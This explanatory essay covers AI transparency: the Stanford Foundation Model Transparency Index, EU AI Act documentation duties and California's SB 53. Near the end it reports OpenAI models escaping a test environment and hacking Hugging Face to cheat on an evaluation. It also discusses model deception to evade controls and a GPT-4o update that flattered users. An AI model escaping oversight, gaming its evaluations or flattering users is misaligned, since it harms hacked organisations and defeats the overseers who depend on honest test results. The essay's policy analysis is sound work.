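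Some companies explained why they withheld information. Anthropic's report cites competitive advantage and intellectual property for 27 indicators. Google argued that figures for computing power, combined with a model's design and a summary of its data, could help competitors or attackers work out how it had built the model. It also worried that details about training data would help people plant harmful material in it. These reasons are somewhat persuasive for computing and data, but they do not explain why so few companies publish the results of their risk evaluations.

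### How far companies withdrew information

The 17-point fall in the average score overstates how much companies' behaviour changed. The 2025 edition added four companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which averaged 21.5. The nine companies in both editions fell by only five or six points on average, so about two-thirds of the drop comes from the change in the set of companies. Still, seven of those nine scored lower, which the average obscures because IBM and Writer made large gains.

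The 2025 index also changed most of its indicators: 55 were new, 36 were revised and nine stayed the same. Some of the revisions made points harder to earn. A company could previously earn a point for describing its model's abilities as broadly as "text generation", an unhelpful entry that also appeared in some early model cards. In 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model for.

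Company participation also fell. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies its team contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024. Reports written by companies averaged 54 points, while those written by the team averaged 25. Companies can disclose unpublished information in their own reports, but those that decline to write one may also be more secretive to begin with. Anthropic and Mistral both wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, at least one of them because its flagship also changed from a model anyone could download to a closed one.

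Even after these allowances, some companies did become more secretive. Meta said in 2024 that it had trained its model on 16,000 chips of one type. For Llama 4, it disclosed the type of chip and the total hours but not the number of chips, and it published no technical report. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power, and its system card for o3 contained much less than the one for GPT-4 about how it enforces its usage rules. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data, the computing power it used and the resulting emissions in 2024, but none of these in 2025.

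These companies released new models with less information than they had given for older ones, and left the older information in place. A reader of the latest card would not notice the loss without comparing it with the earlier card. Wan and colleagues give examples of such losses but no total, so the exact share of the fall in scores that these losses explain is unknown. The evidence that companies now disclose less is good for Meta and OpenAI but weak for Amazon, Anthropic and Google, whose scores fell by six points or less on a harder set of questions.

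### The objection from open projects

Lambert, Biderman and colleagues argued in 2023 that the index measures how well a company has documented a commercial product, and therefore misjudges open projects. Biderman had worked on the Pile and its datasheet, which are examples of the kind of openness the critics thought the index undervalued.

The original indicators give their argument some support. More than a third concerned distribution and use, including usage policies and their enforcement. A research group that puts its weights, data and code online has no customers to suspend and cannot count its users, so it would lose many of these points even though outsiders could examine almost everything it had made. A company could earn them by publishing a few pages of policy while keeping its training data secret. OpenAI ranked just above Stability AI in 2023, although Stability AI had released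 its image model's weights and trained it on LAION's public dataset.

However, three of the top four developers in 2023 (Meta, Hugging Face and Stability AI) had released their models' weights. Developers of open models have also averaged higher scores than closed developers in every edition, mainly because they disclose more about data and computing.

Several later changes answer parts of the criticism. Developers can now get usage points by explaining that they have no usage data, which helps those who release models for download. Companies can also earn points for releasing training code and for describing their data well enough for others to reassemble it. Lambert was an outside reviewer of the 2025 indicators. The 2025 edition leaves out non-profit and academic developers because their practices differ from those of companies. This avoids misjudging them, but readers cannot use the index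 to compare a company's disclosures with those of a fully open project.

In other ways the index has moved further in the direction its critics disliked. Wan and colleagues added indicators on the developer's organisation chart, its plans for future products and its largest government contracts, to learn more about companies as well as their technology. The critics' description is therefore still largely accurate, but it is now closer to a statement of the index's purpose than an objection. The 2025 results also show that open weights are no substitute for documentation. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all let people download their models but averaged 30 points.

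### What a score of 95 means

Each indicator is worth one point. IBM earned one for its organisation chart, which shows, for example, that 26% of the model team works under the director for model safety. It earned another for its risk evaluation, which consists of seven scores between 0.81 and 0.87 on AttaQ, a set of test prompts published by IBM researchers. Anthropic also earned one point for its risk evaluation of Claude 4, which took up much of a system card.

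Developers also choose which risks to report on, and a company gets the point if it publishes results for most of the risks on its own list. IBM's list covers explicit content, deception, discrimination, harmful information, violence, substance abuse and leaks of personal information. A hospital that wanted Granite to summarise patients' notes could not learn from these scores how often the model leaves out an allergy. Even if a company earned all 100 points, the hospital might still not know, because points depend on what the company discloses and not on whether its tests cover a particular use.

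Some of the points IBM received also show how generously the scorers could interpret answers. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists Granite 3.3 as the model under review, but the risk scores in IBM's report are for Granite 3.0. A customer using the newer version would have to assume that three updates had not changed those scores. IBM also said it had taken no measurements before safety training because the model was not yet suitable for the tests, and the scorers accepted this explanation. Wan and colleagues then counted IBM among the three companies that had published an evaluation of how well their safeguards work, but IBM's answer does not support that claim.

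A developer that says it has no risk thresholds, or no programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws, gets the same point as one that describes its own in detail. This is fair in a measure of transparency, since customers are better off knowing that a precaution is missing. But the ranking does not measure safety, so IBM's 49-point lead over Anthropic is not evidence that Granite behaves better than Claude.

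Any other weights would also have been open to dispute, and readers do not have to rely on the total. The team publishes each company's answers with the scores and the reasons for them, which is how the problems with IBM's report came to light. A buyer who cares mostly about safety can look at the five risk indicators, where IBM got full marks and AI21 Labs, Anthropic and OpenAI got three each. The Stanford centres that house the index have partnerships with Google and IBM. Wan and colleagues disclose this and say that it did not affect the scores. Publishing the details also offers some protection against bias, because readers can check each of IBM's 95 points.

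### What developers can report only after release

A high score does not show that a model is well tested, but the index covers some information that no model card could contain on the day of release. OpenAI could not have said in January 2021 that LAION would use CLIP to filter training images, or on 25 April 2025 how users would react to the new GPT-4o. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can learn such things within days or months, and the downstream indicators cover whether it discloses them.

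Data on how people use a model would make its test results easier to interpret. Suppose a developer reports that 10% of conversations with its chatbot are about health and 1% are about law, but its model card contains twenty legal benchmarks and one medical one. Readers could see that the tests do not match how people use the model, and the developer would know to add medical benchmarks.

Companies publish little about how people use their models. None of the 13 gave detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model. Anthropic has done the most to describe what people use a model for, with findings from a million consumer conversations and studies of the work tasks people give to Claude, yet it got only three of the five points for usage data. Writer got all five, but like IBM it said that it lacks important information about how its customers use its models. The highest scores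 on this topic therefore do not identify the most informative companies.

Reports of misuse are another kind of evidence that accumulates after release. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) discusses the threat report Anthropic published in September 2026. The report describes people who used Anthropic's models to work on a surveillance system monitoring about 25 million SIM cards in Mali and on guidance software for weapons in Yemen. No list of intended uses would have included these, and governments and other developers would not have learned what to look for from a general warning about misuse. But Anthropic chooses which cases to publish and can report only those it detects, so readers cannot tell from them how common misuse is or whether a competitor that publishes nothing has less of it.

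Wallace works for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that has published its own recommendations on what AI companies should disclose, and Allison-Hope consults for it. They want companies to start by asking who will read a disclosure and what decision it might inform. By that standard, a single total out of 100 is of limited use. A security team needs to know how attackers have used a model, and a hospital needs error rates on medical notes, but neither can tell from a company's score whether the company has published that information.

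Use is hardest to document for models that people download. IBM knows that people have downloaded Granite millions of times, but not in which countries or for what purpose. Better reporting by IBM would not change that, because only the companies that run the model have the information. Someone would have to collect reports from these deployers to learn how people use an open-weight model and what goes wrong, and the index does not cover most of them.

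## Documentation required by law in the European Union and California

Taking part in the transparency index is voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) require documentation by law. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The main difference is that California requires developers to publish most of their documentation, while the European Union requires them to send most of it to regulators, a contrast that the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) drew soon after SB 53 passed.

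### The Model Documentation Form

According to the law firm Kennedys, the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for the AI Office (the part of the European Commission that supervises these models), information for companies that build on the model, and a public summary of the training content. A Code of Practice published in July 2025 offers a voluntary way to meet these duties. Developers that sign it record the first two kinds of information in the Commission's *Model Documentation Form*.

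The entry on intended uses has a recommended length of 200 words. A developer can list either the uses it intends or the uses it prohibits. The Commission's examples of intended uses include translation, customer support and a "variety of natural language tasks", the last of which is as vague as the "text generation" on some early model cards. A developer that lists only prohibited uses doesn't have to name anything the model is good at. A hospital could learn from such an entry that it may use the model to summarise patients' notes, but not whether anyone has tested the model on such notes.

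Another entry covers the kinds of product the model can or should not be built into. The Commission's examples include conversational assistants, decision support and surveillance. This entry suits an open-ended model better, because there are far fewer kinds of product than tasks. A developer doesn't have to list everything an autonomous system might do to know that its model is too unreliable to run one.

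The form has a column for each group of readers. Companies that build on a model, called deployers in earlier sections, are "downstream providers" in the Act.

| What the developer records | AI Office | National authorities | Deployers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended or prohibited uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kinds of product the model can or should not go into | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tools, hardware and software needed to build on it | No | No | Yes |
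| Number of parameters | To two significant figures | Range | Range |
| Kinds of training data source; how the developer cleaned the data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the developer obtained the data and checked them for illegal content and bias | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training method and the reasons for it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Computation used in training | To two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
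| Energy used in training | Yes | Yes | No |

Developers should give deployers the entries on the form that are intended for them without waiting for a request. They provide the entries intended for the AI Office and national authorities only if the AI Office requests them, and it may request only what it strictly needs for a stated purpose. Officials must keep the answers confidential, and developers do not have to publish any of the form.

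For a model with 73 billion parameters, the AI Office could learn the exact number, but a deployer would learn only that it is between 50 and 100 billion. Few deployers need more precision than that, and they are more likely to need test results, which the form leaves out. Developers describe the size and character of their test data but not how well the model performed, so the form has no counterpart to the metrics and quantitative analyses in a model card.

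Developers of the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risks, must also assess and reduce those risks. Systemic risks are dangers to society, such as threats to public safety or democratic processes, so a clinic worried about wrong drug doses needs different tests.

A company that modifies someone else's model can become responsible for documenting it. The Code's transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025) limits this duty to the modification and has the company name the original model in the form, which spares small developers a lot of work. However, further training can change behaviour unrelated to its purpose, as when a Llama model became less safe after someone adapted it to call software functions. Open-source models are generally exempt from the Code unless they pose systemic risks, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

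### The public summary of training content

The summary of training content is the one document that the Act makes every developer of a general-purpose model publish. The Commission issued a template for it in July 2025, in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), and described it as a "common minimal baseline". Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, explain how it works. It is six pages long and has three sections:

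- The developer identifies itself and the model, and gives broad information about the types of data, such as text or images.
- It describes its sources under six headings: public datasets, private datasets, web pages it collected itself, data from users, synthetic data and anything else.
- It explains how it respected website owners' objections to data mining and how it removed illegal content.

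Developers that collect web pages must also list the sites that supplied the most data, as the law firm Pinsent Masons points out. The Act calls for a summary that is broad in scope rather than technically detailed, because the summary is meant to help people enforce their rights, especially copyright and data protection. This summary is much less demanding than a datasheet such as LAION's, which has 59 questions.

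Even so, developers were slow to comply. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reported in December that there were no meaningful summaries for GPT-5, Gemini 3 or Mistral's latest models. Blankvoort and colleagues could find only five summaries for any models by 12 January 2026. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, where two of those researchers work, had found 39 by 7 August, five days after the AI Office gained the power to impose fines. Its latest tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists 80. Some of the increase comes from new models and more searching. But most of the large American developers had published nothing in the first five months and now have summaries for many of their models, so the prospect of fines probably helped.

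The lab gave Anthropic's summary for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The summary is more systematic than the short description of the data in the system card for the same models. Maynard, who collects the summaries in a dataset, notes in *EU AI Act* that each one gives a size range for every type of data, a cut-off date, and a yes or no for each kind of source. A reader can find out, for example, whether Anthropic trained the models on data from users, and compare the answer with those of other companies.

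The summaries provide much less information about particular websites. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no developer had named the sites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly taking its users' comments to train Claude, and neither Reddit nor its users could use the summaries to check that claim. The lab also objects to Anthropic's statement that "some data" was collected up to a given date, which leaves unclear when Anthropic collected the rest.

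Other developers filled in the same template much better. Pleias, a small developer, got A+ on both measures for one of its summaries, and the Swiss AI Initiative got an A and an A+ for its model Apertus. None of the summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta scored above C+ on either measure. Developers that train only on open data have less reason to withhold information, but their summaries show that the template's questions can be answered.

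The lab also lists 46 models that it thinks should have a summary but for which it found none. Four are versions of Granite from IBM, which ranks first in the transparency index. The list is preliminary, and some of the summaries may exist but be hard to find. The lab found OpenAI's only on a general help page about the AI Act. It can also be unclear whether a model needs its own summary. OpenAI published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, which would be allowed if Sol is only a modest modification of Luna.

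### European enforcement in December 2026

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed other parts of the AI Act but left the duties for general-purpose models in place. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the AI Office has had the power since 2 August to request documents, obtain access to a model to test it, and order a developer to correct problems. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For models released before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to publish a training summary.

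The postponed rules concern high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They will apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. These rules apply to particular uses, where the Model Documentation Form is weakest. A developer must document its general-purpose model now, but a company that builds a recruitment tool on it does not have to meet the high-risk rules for another year.

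The Omnibus also made the AI Office the only supervisor of systems built by the developer of the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. One body can therefore examine both GPT-5 and ChatGPT. The Office may not have enough staff for this. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study that judged its projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for general-purpose models by 2030. Since the Office sees the form only when it asks, a staff shortage would leave many forms unread. It has, however, started to look into the training summaries, according to the AI Accountability Lab.

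### What California requires at release

SB 53 covers frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any further training by the developer. The EU's duties on systemic risk start at 10²⁵. Chae and colleagues point out that the risk disclosures in both laws apply mainly above these thresholds. Most models shared on Hugging Face are well below them.

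AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) places some duties on all frontier developers and others only on "large" ones, which have annual revenue above $500 million.

| What the developer discloses | Which developers | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report: website, contact point, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, general restrictions on use | All | The public, by the time of release |
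| Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the role of outside evaluators, and other steps taken under the company's framework | Large | The public, in the same report |
| A framework for managing catastrophic risk | Large | The public, with a review every year |
| Summary of catastrophic risks from using its models internally | Large | California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months |
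| Critical safety incidents | All | The same office, within 15 days of discovery |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must do so by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or evading control.

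The entry on intended uses can be very short, because the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures" (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). A developer can also comply by including the required information in a system card. A card that refers readers to a usage policy, as the one for Mythos 5 does, covers restrictions more easily than intended uses.

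California's law requires a new report for a substantially modified model, but each large developer sets its own criteria for which changes are substantial and explains them in its framework. A company could therefore skip the report for an update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users. That update's harm also fell far short of the law's definition of a catastrophic risk.

Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This resembles METR's arrangement with Anthropic on redactions. But the law requires only summaries of risk assessments, and the redaction rules don't apply when a company leaves a bad result out of a summary.

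An incident counts as critical only if it injured someone, caused catastrophic harm, or involved a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The deception must happen outside a test meant to provoke it and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If an incident puts anyone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to give the legislature anonymised totals until 2027.

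### SB 53's first year

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, with a system card. It was the first model that OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI's published framework called for special safeguards at that level, to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards.

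OpenAI answered that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous". It had said in the system card that the safeguards were needed only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had found no such autonomy through its tests and internal experts, though it conceded that it had no definitive way to measure it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that had backed SB 53, saw no ambiguity in the framework. California's attorney general, the only official who can sue under the law, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

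The card gave outsiders a lot of information, including the risk rating, the company's reasoning and the safeguards it had decided against. Without both documents, the Midas Project could not have compared OpenAI's promise with its conduct. The group used the same method for its September complaint about missing risk tiers. But SB 53 holds large companies to promises that they word themselves, so a company can make its promises harder to break by keeping them vague.

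The OpenAI models that escaped from their test environment in July also hacked Hugging Face, reportedly to find information that would help them cheat on an internal evaluation (Fortune, 2026). Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California concluded the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. OpenAI also did not owe the public a transparency report on the models, because it had not released them. People learned of the hack because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

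In August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. The extension would cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. This would close the gap that the July hack revealed, but it would not necessarily cover an escape in which the models did not break into any other systems.

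*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, reviews SB 53 a year after its passage. It describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy, with companies designing their own precautions and disclosing the evidence for them, and government bodies checking their claims. Much of that checking had yet to happen in November 2026. Singer and colleagues want California to build up its capacity to evaluate models and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They also treat some basic choices as ones the state has yet to make, such as how detailed the companies' frameworks should be. By November 2026, one of the report's writers had moved to Anthropic, another to the office that receives the incident reports, and one of its advisers to OpenAI.

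New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier models that rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). The Next Web considers the two states' requirements stronger than California's.

### Confidential filing or publication

Confidential filing works well for details that would be dangerous or costly to publish. For example, Anthropic could tell a regulator which class of biological agent it left unnamed in its Mythos 5 card, without telling anyone else. Google's objection to disclosing computing figures is also weaker if only officials see them.

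But a confidential answer is useful only if an official asks for it, understands it and acts on it. The Midas Project could not have compared OpenAI's framework with its system cards if OpenAI had given them only to a regulator. A job applicant rejected by a recruitment tool cannot read the developer's form or the parts of it that the tool's maker received.

Companies that have to publish documentation have reasons to be vague. A copyright holder could use a list of crawled websites in court, and California can penalise a large developer for breaking a commitment in its framework. The AI Accountability Lab found that Microsoft wrote in its training summaries that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content. This wording does not commit Microsoft to using the method, and a reader cannot tell whether it filtered the data for a particular model.

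Required fields at least make such gaps easy to see. A model card that named no websites looked complete before the template, which has a field for them that developers have visibly left empty. Researchers can also count the missing answers and compare companies, as the AI Accountability Lab has done.

Developers cannot fill in a required field with information that nobody has. OpenAI had to judge GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy from indirect tests because no definitive test existed. The European form lets a developer enter "N/A" for training energy if its hardware supplier cannot provide the figures. Intended uses are the hardest case because a developer can list only the uses it has in mind, not those its customers will invent. Reports of incidents and actual use after release are therefore more valuable than a longer list of intended uses, and SB 53's narrow definition of an incident is a more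 serious weakness than its loose entry on uses.

The EU could adopt California's rule that developers must describe what they redact, which would tell European readers what kinds of information they are missing. California could copy the AI Office's power to demand documents and test a model, so that the state could check a company's statements before a watchdog or journalist found a reason to doubt them.

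### Objections from developers and from civil society

Developers objected most to the prospect of many overlapping rules. In August 2025, Lehane (2025) asked California's governor, on OpenAI's behalf, to treat compliance with international and federal frameworks as compliance with state law (*Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that if another five or ten states adopt their own definitions, developers will find the resulting patchwork increasingly hard to comply with.

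That concern is reasonable, but SB 53 adds little work for a company that already publishes system cards. Companies can use those cards as their transparency reports, and the Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard for incident reports. Legislators had also removed most of what companies found burdensome. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, they dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. They also made the assessments of internal use confidential and limited some categories of critical incident to those that cause harm. Anthropic supported the bill. OpenAI backed it only after the governor had signed it, and less than a year later was asking for a stronger version.

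Civil-society groups think too little remains in California's law. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that the law "merely provides disclosure of intentions", but that controlling catastrophic risk requires verified compliance. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law basically asks a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it.

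Defenders reply that AI changes too fast for detailed rules. AEI considers required transparency "the right starting point" for this reason, and Singer and colleagues argue that acting too early could lock in policies that don't work. The July hack partly supports both sides. A list of mandatory tests written in 2025 might well have missed it, but the incident rules didn't cover it either, because legislators had limited them to a few extreme outcomes.

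Verification is the harder objection to answer. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This prediction was largely correct in the first year. A small watchdog group made both prominent allegations against OpenAI based on public documents, and it could not check them against the models or the test records.
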